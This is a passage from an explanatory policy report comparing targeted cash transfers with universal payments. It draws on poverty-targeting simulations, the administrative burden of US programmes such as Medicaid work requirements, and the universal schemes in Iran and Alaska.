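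"Almost as well" overstates how the universal payment performed. It lifted 2.9% of the population out of poverty, compared with 3.7% for the standard test and 4.5% for the quantile regression. It also closed about 20% of the poverty gap, compared with 27% for the standard test and 35% for the two improved ones. Even under the best method, more than three-quarters of the poor were still poor.

The size of the payments explains much of this. Spreading the budget over everyone gave each person about 5% of the poverty line, enough to lift only those who were already just below it. The standard test, with its cut-off at the poverty line, selected about 8% of people, so each recipient got roughly 65% of the line. For most poor recipients that was far more than they needed to escape poverty, and the excess could have helped others. Quantile regression selected around 40% of people, so each got about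 an eighth of the line, which lifted more people out of poverty.

The standard test did worse than the basic income in Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali, the three countries where it selected the fewest people. In Mali's sample the whole budget went to a single household that was not poor, so poverty did not fall. These results are a strong argument against using a poverty line as the cut-off but a weaker one against targeting, because a government can choose how many people to cover, as Hanna and Olken did in their simulations.

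When its weights were outdated, the standard test reduced poverty less than simpler rules did, even with current information about households. On average across the five countries with repeated surveys, the test reduced the poverty rate from 20% to only 18.6%, while an equal payment to everyone reduced it to 17.0% and payments for children reduced it to 16.8%.

That average depends heavily on the two most populous countries, Ethiopia and Nigeria, where the outdated test missed 99% and 96% of the poor and again selected so few people that most of the money went to a small minority. In Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, a test with the same outdated weights still reduced the poverty rate more than a basic income did. When Brown and colleagues used old household information as well as old weights, the test did only slightly better than a basic income in Malawi and did worse in Tanzania and Uganda.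 A government that cannot update its register regularly therefore has much less reason to prefer a proxy means test.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates the budget needed to reach a set poverty rate, whereas the simulations above start with a fixed budget. It uses household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Across the sample, 13% of people were below the poverty line of $2.15 a day, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. The goal was to reduce the rate to 1% in every country.

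The cheapest targeted payments that could achieve this reduction in the poverty gap would cost $211 billion a year. A government that knew exactly what each household consumed could achieve the same reduction for $52 billion, so imperfect information multiplies the cost by about four. The targeted payments would cost 19% as much as a basic income of $2.15 a day for everyone, which implies that the basic income would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

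Paying everyone a full poverty-line income would give most poor people more than they need to reach that line, however, because they already have some income. Sahoo and colleagues therefore also considered smaller universal payments, set in each country at the lowest equal amount per person that would reach the 1% target. The targeted payments would cost 57% as much as these. This figure is more useful to a government choosing between the two approaches, and it still implies a large saving.

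The targeted payments are cheap partly because they vary in size. They follow a rule that minimizes the poverty gap:

t(x) = max(0, z − q_λ(x))

Here t(x) is the payment to a household with visible traits x, and z is the poverty line. The term q_λ(x) is the consumption level that a share λ of households with those traits fall below. The government chooses one value of λ for the whole country, and a lower λ costs more.

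Suppose λ is 10%. Among large families in houses with earth floors, 10% consume less than $1.25 per person a day, so every such family gets $0.90 per person. Among small families in brick houses, 10% consume less than $1.95, so each gets $0.20. Among families with a car, 10% consume less than $2.60, so none of them gets a payment. After the payments, 10% of families in each of the first two groups are still poor, compared with fewer than 10% of families with a car.

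An extra cent for everyone in a group reduces poverty only among those still below the line, so the money does the most good in the group with the highest remaining poverty rate. A government should therefore shift money to that group until the remaining rate is the same in every group it pays. This rule also prevents a common abuse of poverty targets, in which officials lower the poverty rate by paying the people closest to the line and neglecting the poorest.

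Targeting the gap in this way did not make it more expensive to reduce the poverty rate, and it reduced overall welfare only slightly. When Sahoo and colleagues instead used the same budgets to maximize the average logarithm of consumption, a measure of welfare that also counts gains to people above the poverty line, welfare was only about 1% higher.

Real programmes usually pay every recipient the same amount. Even with the best choice of recipients and amount, this would raise the cost of targeting by 39%. In Togo, for example, the best single payment was $1.59 per person a day. Targeted payments that vary in size cost 57% as much as universal payments designed to meet the same target, which implies that equal-sized targeted payments would cost about 79% as much. Paying every recipient the same amount therefore gives up about half of the saving from targeting.

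A conventional proxy means test performed about as well as the more sophisticated method of selecting recipients, as long as researchers also used the data to set the payment size. With payments of the usual size, about 20% of what poor people already consume, the test could not reduce poverty much at any budget, because the payments were too small to lift more than a few households over the poverty line.

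Varying the amounts helps only if the government allows for the errors in its predictions. Brown and colleagues tried giving each household the difference between the poverty line and its predicted consumption, scaled to fit the budget. This reduced the Watts index of poverty only from 0.067 to 0.066, while equal payments to the same households reduced it to 0.048. The formula overestimates what most of the poorest people consume. As a result, the largest payments went to the few households with extremely low predictions, and many poor households got nothing.

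Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, examined this problem using surveys from nine African countries. A household's predicted shortfall below the poverty line may be large partly by chance, particularly when the prediction is imprecise. Yamin's rule adjusts each prediction using its margin of error and the pattern across all households, then bases payments on the results. With the same predictions and budget, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as a rule that used the unadjusted predictions. It could also match the other rule's reduction in the average poverty gap with 6.7% less spending. This saving is much smaller than the increase in people reached because many of the additional recipients get modest payments.

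Targeting gains little where most people are poor. In Sahoo and colleagues' surveys, 84% of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 70% in Malawi fell below the $2.15-a-day poverty line, compared with 1% in Mexico. If more than four in five people need the money, excluding the rest saves little, and the eligibility test will wrongly exclude some of the poor as well. In some of the poorest countries, universal payments cost little more than the best targeted ones.

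In countries with little poverty, poor people are hard to find, but paying everyone wastes far more money than targeting does. Across the sample, the targeted payments cost between 1.3 and 14.7 times the poverty gap. The multiple tended to be higher where poverty was rarer, but those countries also saved the most by targeting.

The cost also rises steeply as the goal approaches zero poverty. A few poor households look exactly like comfortable ones in the data, so reaching them all would require something close to a basic income. The $211 billion estimate is for a goal that leaves 1% of people in each country extremely poor. It also assumes that governments have up-to-date information and excludes administrative costs.

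### Why the studies disagree

Differences in poverty rates explain part of the disagreement, but not the results of Brown and colleagues. Their main comparison counts the poorest 20% as poor in every country, so four-fifths of a universal payment goes to people who are not poor. The basic income did almost as well as targeting in their simulations because the standard test selected too few people and its data aged quickly. In Sahoo and colleagues' poorest countries, it did almost as well because nearly everyone needed the money. Better targeting could therefore change Brown and colleagues' result, but not the result in those countries.

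The studies also measure success differently. Someone whose consumption rises from 50% to 95% of the poverty line is much better off, but the poverty rate does not change. Hanna and Olken's welfare function and the Watts index both give that gain great weight. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, targeting with the standard test reduced the Watts index by 28%, compared with 22% for a basic income, so their results are closer to Hanna and Olken's than their conclusions suggest.

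All of these simulations assume that a dollar raises any household's consumption by exactly a dollar. In practice, some families can use cash to buy tools or start a business, and their incomes may rise by more than the payment. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data on 4,749 households eligible for a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya. With machine learning, they predicted which half would be poorest without the money and which half would gain most from it. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains, but the increase in consumption from the transfers was 64% larger in the second group.

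Under standard welfare functions, a planner would choose at least as many households from those that gained most as from the poorest. This is evidence against always paying the very poorest first, but it does not support paying everyone, because the programme had already limited eligibility to about 35% to 40% of households in each village. The ranking also depended on the outcome measured. The poorest households appeared to gain more on an index of food security, although the researchers think household size may have distorted this result.

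The remaining difference between the studies is the budget. Brown and colleagues set each country's budget equal to its poverty gap. Sahoo and colleagues found that getting close to zero poverty costs about four times the reduction in the gap, even with the best available rule. The countries and poverty lines differ, but with a difference this large, it is unsurprising that most poor people stayed poor in the African simulations. Much of that failure was due to a shortage of money and would have occurred under any feasible method of sharing it.

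The budget also determines which mistakes matter most. *Measurement and Interpretation* points out that when there is too little money to cover all the poor, every payment to someone who is not poor uses money that could have gone to someone who is. Reducing inclusion errors then helps reduce exclusion errors. If the budget can already cover all the poor, removing a better-off recipient saves money but does not help a poor household that the test has missed.

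A dividend from an investment fund is close to a fixed budget in any one year, since the fund's returns do not grow when more people share them. Legislators choose the total for a tax-funded payment, and Hanna and Olken acknowledge that legislators may provide more when more voters benefit. Across the 34 countries, the total would have to be about 75% larger for equal payments to everyone in a country to match the best targeted payments.

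## What checking eligibility costs the state and the applicant

Indonesia and Peru would save very little by no longer checking who is poor, though supporters of universal payments often argue that such savings could be used to pay more people. Hanna and Olken report that Indonesia spends about $42 million every three years on updating its register of households, plus $1.1 million a year on running it. This averages $15.1 million a year, or 0.8% of the $1.83 billion transfer budget in their simulations. Peru spends $10.8 million every three years plus $1.1 million a year, which together average 1.7% of a $274 million budget.

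If Indonesia abolished the register and shared the savings equally, each of its roughly 240 million people would gain about six cents a year. Even the 0.8% figure is probably too high, because it assigns to one programme the cost of a system that other programmes also use. The most effective programme in the simulations paid 19% of the population, so extending the same payment to everyone would take more than five times the budget.

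Checks are cheap in these countries because they are crude. Once every three years, an interviewer records what the floor is made of and whether the household has a refrigerator, and nobody looks at payslips. Updating the register every year at the same cost per round would raise Indonesia's cost to about 2.4% of the budget. That is still small, so the cost of a survey is a weak reason for paying people from an old list.

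### Administrative costs in four American programmes

Income tests in the United States involve more documents and more frequent checks. The first three figures below are approximate, cover 2024, and come from the accounts of the responsible federal agencies. Their bases differ slightly, so small differences between them mean little.

| Programme | What officials must establish | Administrative cost |
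|---|---|---:|
| Social Security (pensions and disability insurance) | Work record, and age or disability | 0.5% of all spending |
| SNAP (help with buying food) | Household income, some assets, work status | 6% of federal spending, before states' own costs |
| Supplemental Security Income, or SSI (cash for poor people who are old or disabled) | Income, assets, living arrangements, and age or disability | 7–8% of benefits |
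| Georgia Pathways (health insurance for poor adults who work) | Income, and 80 hours of work or similar activity a month | About two-thirds of spending, 2021 to mid-2025 |

Social Security is cheap to run because employers already report wages for payroll tax. Officials can calculate a pension from those records, usually once, and then pay it until the recipient dies. The same agency runs Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which limits a single recipient to $2,000 in countable assets. SSI payments also change with earnings and living arrangements, so staff have to keep recalculating them.

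The gap between these two programmes overstates the cost of a means test. Most SSI recipients qualify through a disability, so staff have to review their medical records. The disability part of Social Security has no means test, yet administration takes about 2% of its spending, several times the share for pensions.

The relative cost of checking eligibility also depends on the size of the payment. An eligibility check that costs $60 per person a year would consume 0.25% of a $24,000 pension, 2.7% of a $2,250 food benefit and 6% of a $1,000 dividend like the one in Senator Sanders's bill. Means-testing a small AI dividend would be expensive relative to the payment, even for a very efficient agency.

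Georgia's scheme for providing Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is the extreme case. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Georgia had spent $54.2 million on administration by mid-2025, 88% of it federal money (Digital Government Hub, *Medicaid Demonstrations*, 2025). ProPublica reported that this was twice what the scheme had spent on health care.

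The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that most of the money went on changing how the state determines eligibility and enrols people, and on technology and training that Georgia duplicated while it fought the Biden administration in court. Far fewer people enrolled than the state had projected, so a large fixed cost was spread over few people. Administration would take a much smaller share of spending in a bigger, older scheme. Michelle Rosenberg, a director at the audit office, told Stateline that some states might need to spend less than Georgia and others more.

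### What a claimant has to do

These accounts leave out the applicant's time. An agency can reduce its own costs by closing an office or replacing a clerk with an online form, but the work then passes to applicants. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burden on applicants into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, journeys and interviews. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs.

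In a hypothetical case, an employer cuts the shifts of a home-care worker with a nine-year-old son, and a colleague tells her about food assistance. She had assumed it was only for people without jobs. The official website gives one limit for gross income and another for net income, and she cannot match either to her payslip. Many people would give up at this point, before contacting any official.

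An applicant fills in the form on her phone, photographs four payslips and asks her landlord for a letter confirming the rent, which takes him a week to write. She misses the benefits office's interview call because she is with a client, and the next day she spends an hour on hold to arrange another. The interviewer asks who else sleeps in the flat and where a $200 deposit came from, which was a loan from her sister. The interview leaves her feeling accused, and she will dread the next call.

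Suppose a woman starts receiving a benefit, and six months later the office posts a renewal form to her old address. When nobody replies, the office stops paying her. Her income has not changed, but she has to submit a new application and live without the money until the office decides.

KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* describes Schmeeka Simpson, who has three jobs and lost her food assistance after technical problems made her miss a renewal deadline.

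Many eligible people can fail to complete a claim even when no single step is very hard. If a claim has six steps and 90% of the eligible people who reach each step complete it, only 53% finish (0.9⁶ = 0.53).

Renewals show most clearly that procedure alone can end a benefit, because recipients have already proved their need once. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied SNAP recipients in San Francisco, whose renewal interviews were assigned effectively random dates, unrelated to need. Recipients with interviews late in the month had less time to reschedule a missed one before their benefits ran out, and they were less likely to keep their benefits.

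### When hassle keeps the right people away

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a government that cannot tell who is poor can make a benefit tiresome to claim, so that people with little need of it choose not to apply. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. Queuing, for example, wastes applicants' time, but if it deters enough of these people, the government can pay the others more, and they may end up better off despite the wait.

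The argument depends on who finds it worthwhile to apply. A person applies if:

π × v > c

Here π is the person's chance of passing the test, v is the benefit's value to them, and c is the burden of applying. A longer queue raises c for everyone. It sorts people well if those with little need also have a low π or a low v, but badly if those in the greatest need have the highest c.

Suppose a benefit is worth $50 and applying takes three hours. A labourer who earns $2 an hour would give up $6 in wages to apply. He has a 60% chance of passing the eligibility check, so he can expect $30, and he applies. A shopkeeper who earns $8 an hour would give up $24 for an expected $5, because she has only a 10% chance of passing, so she doesn't apply. Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped for this result. But if the labourer has injured his leg and would have to pay a driver $40 to reach the office, he doesn't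 apply either, even though he now needs the money more.

In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Purnamasari and colleagues (2016) worked with the Indonesian government to test an application requirement in 400 villages where Program Keluarga Harapan, a cash transfer for very poor families, was expanding. In some villages, officials automatically enrolled households that passed an asset-based test. In others, households had to travel to a registration site, wait and then take the same test, which took about three hours in all. Recipients in the villages that required applications consumed roughly 20% less per person than recipients in the other villages.

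Better-off households chose not to apply mainly because they expected to fail the eligibility test, and less because of the value of their time. Their decision kept many ineligible households from being paid, because there are so many better-off households and even an accurate test will wrongly pass a few in every hundred.

In the earlier example of 100 households, the test passed 12 of the 20 poor households and 8 of the 80 others. If a quarter of the poor and half of the others had not applied, it would have passed nine poor households and four others. Inclusion error would fall from 40% to 31%, but exclusion error would rise from 40% to 55%. On the same budget of $2,000, each recipient would get $154 instead of $100. Poor households as a group would receive $1,385 instead of $1,200, although three more of them would get nothing.

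The researchers also made applying harder in some villages, by moving the registration site farther away or requiring both spouses to attend, but this did not improve targeting further. A small effort was enough to deter people who expected to be rejected, and any extra effort only took up applicants' time. The result also depended on households guessing correctly whether they would pass. A family can probably tell that a motorcycle and a tiled floor will count against it, but an applicant facing several pages of American income rules may have no idea whether they will pass.

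In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. Applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions were among those most affected.

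If the office closures had screened applicants well, applications would have fallen by a larger percentage than awards. In a hypothetical area, 500 of 1,000 applicants succeed before a closure and 420 of 900 succeed afterwards, so applications fall by 10% and awards by 16%. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or some who still applied did so badly without help and were turned down. Both are failures of targeting. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have done more harm than longer journeys or a lack of information.

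Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, found nearly the opposite for SNAP. They studied 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for the program but were not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled unaided, so the existing barriers had been keeping out the less needy among the eligible.

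The structure of the two benefits may explain the difference. SNAP pays less as income rises, and at the time an eligible person living alone could receive as little as $16 a month. Someone due $16 has good reason not to spend an afternoon on forms, but someone due ten times as much will probably persist. A disability benefit can replace most of a person's income, so most applicants care about getting it. Their success depends on whether they can assemble medical evidence, and illness and poor schooling make that harder.

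The hassle of applying tends to deter people with less need when it requires only a modest amount of time, the benefit is worth much more to the poor, and people can predict the result. It tends to deter the needy when it requires literacy, transport, good health or a stable address, as most means tests in rich countries do.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo give a reason not to use their result to defend red tape. The argument for ordeals assumes that people who do not apply have correctly judged that the benefit is not worth the trouble. If they do not apply because they wrongly believe they are ineligible, helping them enrol can do a great deal of good, even though others are poorer than they are. A letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, which suggests that many were mistaken about their eligibility.

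### Losing a benefit while still entitled to it

Work requirements add another condition for people to document. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours of work or similar activity each month, at first only through a website. More than 18,000 people lost coverage in less than a year before a court halted the requirement in 2019, according to KFF Health News.

*Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of people in Arkansas and neighbouring states. More than 95% of those subject to Arkansas's work requirement already worked enough or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about it. The share without insurance rose among the affected age group, and employment did not increase. The survey was done by telephone and covered a short period, so it could have missed a small or slow effect on work, though it is very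 unlikely to have missed a large one.

The largest test of renewals followed the pandemic. From March 2020 until the end of March 2023, states that accepted extra federal money could not remove people from Medicaid. They then had to review everyone enrolled. By September 2024 they had removed more than 25 million people. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 69% of the removals were for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form.

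Many of the people removed for procedural reasons no longer qualified, or had found insurance through an employer and ignored the letter. The procedural share is therefore a loose upper limit on the share removed wrongly. Before the reviews began, the federal health department predicted that 15 million people would lose coverage, 6.8 million of them while still eligible.

People kept losing coverage after the backlog had cleared. CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, puts procedural losses of coverage at about 12% in recent annual renewals. The agency assumes that about half of the people who lost coverage this way were still eligible.

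More frequent checks multiply such losses. If 5.5% of eligible people drop out at each renewal, the share lost after n renewals is:

1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

One renewal a year removes 5.5% of recipients whose income has not risen, two remove nearly 11%, and four remove 20%. An official who moves from annual to quarterly checks to catch people whose income has risen will therefore also remove about an additional one in seven of those whose income has not.

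### The national Medicaid work requirement

A July 2025 tax and spending law extended Medicaid work requirements to most of the country. They apply to adults aged 19 to 64 in the Medicaid expansion, which 40 states and the District of Columbia have adopted to include people with slightly higher incomes. The expansion covers about 20 million people. To get or keep coverage, these adults must work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month (80 hours at the federal minimum wage). Parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious medical needs are among those exempt.

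Most people subject to the requirement will have to renew every six months instead of once a year. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply.

CMS expects 12% of those who have to comply to fail the requirement. It also expects 7% of those who comply or are exempt to lose coverage for procedural reasons. About 74% of the group has to comply, so these losses amount to about 9% and 6% of everyone enrolled in it. On CMS's assumptions, roughly two in five of those who lose coverage will have complied or been exempt. With enrolment 3.1 to 3.3 million lower in a typical year, that is about 1.3 million people.

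These are assumptions, because CMS decided that the experience of Arkansas and Georgia was too different to use and could not know how often each state would check. Other forecasts of the number of people losing coverage by 2028 range from 3 million to 8.6 million, according to WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*.

The two sides also describe the Medicaid population differently. KFF estimates that 92% of working-age adults on Medicaid either work or report a reason they cannot, as Emory University notes. CMS cites the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which found that 49.6% of "able-bodied" adults on Medicaid did no paid work in 2024. KFF's figure includes carers, students and people who are ill, while the Council's excludes people with disabilities and covers only paid work. In CMS's own scenarios, between 75% and 81% of people meet the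 requirement, so most of those who must produce evidence are people it was never meant to remove.

In the state's accounts, checking eligibility costs little compared with what it saves. CMS expects computer systems for the requirement to cost $1.52 billion through 2036, about 0.4% of the roughly $392 billion by which federal and state Medicaid spending is expected to fall over ten years. But some of that saving comes from care that people who met the rules will no longer receive, and budget offices don't report that amount separately.

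Nebraska was the first state to apply the new Medicaid work reporting requirement, on 1 May 2026 for applicants and on 1 July for people already enrolled. At least 1,090 people lost coverage or were refused it in the first months, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Among those who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had not provided information the state requested.

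The Georgetown centre opposes the requirement, while state officials consider the launch a success, noting that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt and that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because most people got through and most of those who did not failed on paperwork. Neither side knows how many of them worked enough to qualify. The data also include 4,434 applicants who could not enrol for "any other reason", which is enough people to change these findings.

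A rule that exempts people with serious medical needs protects them only if the state can identify them. NPR also described Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with newly diagnosed kidney cancer, diabetes and lung disease. A hospital told him he no longer had coverage, and a call-centre worker said he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and put off seeing a specialist.

Some people may never apply, and counts of denials leave them out. Grabenstein (2026) reports in *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* that a group of Nebraska health centres that usually enrols about 15 people a month in Medicaid enrolled none in May, though these numbers are very small.

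The rest of the country was due to start by 1 January 2027. On 13 November 2026 CMS announced that states could wait until the end of June before refusing or removing anyone solely for failing the requirement, though they must still assess people. States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that about a dozen have said they will, while Iowa, where the requirement took effect on 1 December, has declined. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan to repeal the changes, but President Trump could veto a repeal.

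Such rules can take effect quickly, as they did in SNAP. The same law extended SNAP's existing work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. Participation fell 14%, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. Some of the people who left the program no longer qualified under the new rules. But in Arizona, where participation fell by about half, state officials blamed their own difficulties in carrying out the rules, ABC News reports.

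### What reduces the burden

The most effective remedy is to remove the application. Massachusetts used to place eligible people in a free health insurance plan if they did not choose one themselves. When it stopped, they had to take one extra step to enrol, and enrolment fell by 33%, as Shepard and Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025). The people who no longer enrolled were more likely to be young and healthy, but also more likely to be economically disadvantaged.

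When a check is unavoidable, officials can look at records they already hold before asking for documents. Nebraska can confirm compliance for about three-quarters of the people subject to its work requirement, according to WNYC. Of 2,449 people there who kept their coverage because of work or another qualifying activity, 97% met the $580 income threshold. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families sees this as evidence for relying on wage data, although the state has not said how many of these people it verified without their help.

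Matching records can also go wrong on a large scale. In 2023 CMS discovered that about 30 states had programmed automatic Medicaid renewals to assess whole households instead of each person. Children lost coverage because information about their parents was missing, and states had to restore coverage for nearly 500,000 people. More elaborate automated checks have caused worse failures.

Information helps people claim benefits when it is the main thing they lack. In Indonesia, posted cards brought villages 26% more subsidised rice, and households did not need to apply because they were already on the list. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, sent letters to 35,050 Americans who had filed a tax return but had not claimed a tax credit for low earners. A second reminder led to many more claims, and simplifying the letter increased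 them further. Messages meant to reduce stigma made no difference, though a sentence in a letter is a weak test of how much stigma matters.

*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the messages sent to more than a million Californians about the same credit had a measurable effect. Many of the recipients would have had to file a tax return to get it. A reminder may be enough to get someone to sign and return a form, but people who have to complete a tax return need help. In Pennsylvania, a letter cost about $20 for each additional person enrolled in SNAP, and a letter with personal help cost about $60, which is less than one month of a typical benefit.

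From fiscal year 2028, a 2025 law will make states with high SNAP error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. The error rate includes overpayments and underpayments to recipients, but not eligible people whom an office wrongly turns away. A state can therefore protect its budget by demanding more documents, even if some eligible families then give up.

A universal dividend would avoid most of these problems, although some universal schemes have failed to reach people without a bank account or a fixed address. With a targeted payment, data matching can spare most employees the paperwork. The people who must still prove they are eligible are disproportionately those whose work or illness leaves few records, such as casual labourers paid in cash, unpaid carers and people who have not seen a doctor.

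## What happened in places that paid everyone

Iran, Alaska, Mongolia and the Marshall Islands have paid regular cash to everyone, or to every child, without an income test. The money came mainly from fuel, minerals or a trust fund rather than income taxes, so these schemes are the closest precedents for the proposed AI funds.

### Iran: cash in place of cheap fuel

Iran's government owns the country's oil and gas, and until 2010 it sold energy at home for far less than world prices. Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour (2020), in *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran*, value these subsidies at about $70 billion, a quarter of the country's output. In December 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced on television that the price of bread would double by the next morning and energy prices would rise by 300% to 800%. At the same time he released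 cash that the government had already deposited in households' bank accounts.

The government had meant to compensate only lower-income households, but it had no tax data on personal incomes to identify them, so it made every citizen eligible. To register, households had to present birth certificates and open a special bank account. About 30% failed to do so before registration closed. Women who headed a household also had to prove that they were divorced or widowed.

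Officials reopened registration, and by spring 2011 nearly everyone had signed up. Latecomers waited three months for their first payment but then received what they had missed. Salehi-Isfahani and colleagues found that the poorest and richest tenths of the population were the least likely to take part at first. Rural families took part in greater numbers than urban ones despite having less access to banks, so distance from a branch was probably not the main obstacle.

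About 95% of Iranian households eventually signed up for the cash payments, according to the economists Ali Enami and Nora Lustig in the Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran*. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $40, or 26% of median income. Enami and Lustig estimate that the cash reduced the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%. They compared incomes with and without the payment, so the estimate leaves out the effects of the rest of the reform, which made fuel and bread much more expensive.

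Surveys of actual living standards show a smaller improvement. *Iran*, a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), reports that poverty fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 5.2% in 2011, using a lower poverty line. Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues found that the transfers led the poorest 40% to spend a larger share of their budgets on food and eat more protein.

*Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2017) found no evidence that Iran's cash payments reduced work, except among young people with weak ties to the labour market. Critics had claimed that the payments made poor people work less. The paper compared households for which the payment was large relative to earlier income with those for which it was small, and early recipients with later ones. Service workers seem to have increased their hours, perhaps because some used the cash to expand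 a business. The payment was large enough to make this a serious test, but comparisons between households cannot detect an effect that the scheme had on everyone at once.

Iran's government did not raise the payment with prices, so by 2015–16 it had lost about half its original purchasing power, and the reduction in the poverty rate it produced had fallen from 11.3 percentage points to 6.4. By 2019 the payment was worth 3% of median income. The scheme itself contributed to inflation, because the payments cost the state considerably more than it earned from higher energy prices. The World Bank (2023) notes that pensions kept their value because the government adjusted them for the cost of living.

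Enami and Lustig proposed ending payments to the richest 40% and giving the money to the poorest 40%. Because the two groups are the same size, this would have doubled payments to the poorest and restored roughly the value lost to inflation. But it required the income data that Iran had lacked in 2010. President Hassan Rouhani's government tried several times to remove better-off households, and Iran International's *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts* (2025) attributes the government's failure to the lack of a transparent tax database.

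Rouhani's government in Iran added a second payment in late 2019, after a rise in petrol prices set off widespread unrest. It was meant for the bottom 70% and went to about 60 million people. The World Bank estimates that poverty would have risen by a further 4.1 percentage points without it.

In May 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi's government in Iran finally stopped paying the richest tenth. It raised the payment to 4 million rials a month (about $14) for the poorest 30% and 3 million (about $11) for the next 60%. Three years later the fall of the rial had reduced their value to about $5 and $3.75. In 2025 Masoud Pezeshkian's government prepared to stop paying roughly 18 million more people.

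Protests then pushed Iran's government back towards paying everyone. In January 2026, as it cut import subsidies, it announced a credit of about $7 a month that people could spend only on certain foods. A person's minimum needs cost roughly $200 a month. The cabinet first planned to give the credit to 70% of the population, then 80%, then everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*. The Financial Tribune reported that coverage had grown from about 60 million people to nearly 80 million.

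Ameri (2026) reported in *Iranians struggle to buy food as war drives up prices* that by June residents of Tehran were complaining that the vouchers had not kept up with prices. In October Iran News Update, an outlet hostile to the government, reported that tighter rules could exclude 15 million people (Miller, 2026, *Iran Regime’s Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion*).

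### Alaska: an equal payment without a settled amount

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. The constitution protects the principal, but legislators may spend the earnings. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in the state longer. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it treated newer residents unequally, and later that year the state paid everyone who qualified $1,000. Since then, each year's dividend has been the same for everyone who qualifies. Adults and children qualify if they lived in Alaska throughout the previous calendar year and intend to stay, though some absences and criminal convictions disqualify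 them.

Even a payment without an income test can involve an annual form. Residents have to apply every year between January and March, online or on paper, and parents apply for their children. Someone who misses the deadline normally loses that year's dividend. The state pays by direct deposit or cheque.

More than 600,000 people were due to receive Alaska's 2026 dividend, according to Sabbatini in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. That is more than 80% of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. The rest include recent arrivals and others who do not qualify, as well as people who did not apply, so this gap is not an exclusion error.

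For more than three decades a formula determined the payment:

D = (0.5 × 0.21 × S) / N

Here S is the fund's realised income over five years, and N is the number of recipients. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, S would be $25 billion and about $2.6 billion would go to dividends, or $4,200 for each of 625,000 people. Using five years of income prevented one bad year on the markets from wiping out the dividend.

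The state followed this formula until 2016. Alaska has no personal income tax, and after oil prices collapsed in 2014 it had a very large budget deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which reduced each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

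A 2018 law allowed Alaska to withdraw a set percentage of the Permanent Fund's value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. Legislators did not agree on how to divide this money, and they left the old dividend formula in law but did not follow it. Mike Dunleavy won that year's election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature repeatedly approved less.

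Any increase in Alaska's dividend now comes out of the same budget as schools and other services. Paying each of the 625,000 recipients another $1,000 costs $625 million. The dividend was $992 in 2020 and $1,702 in 2024, but it reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and the state added energy relief.

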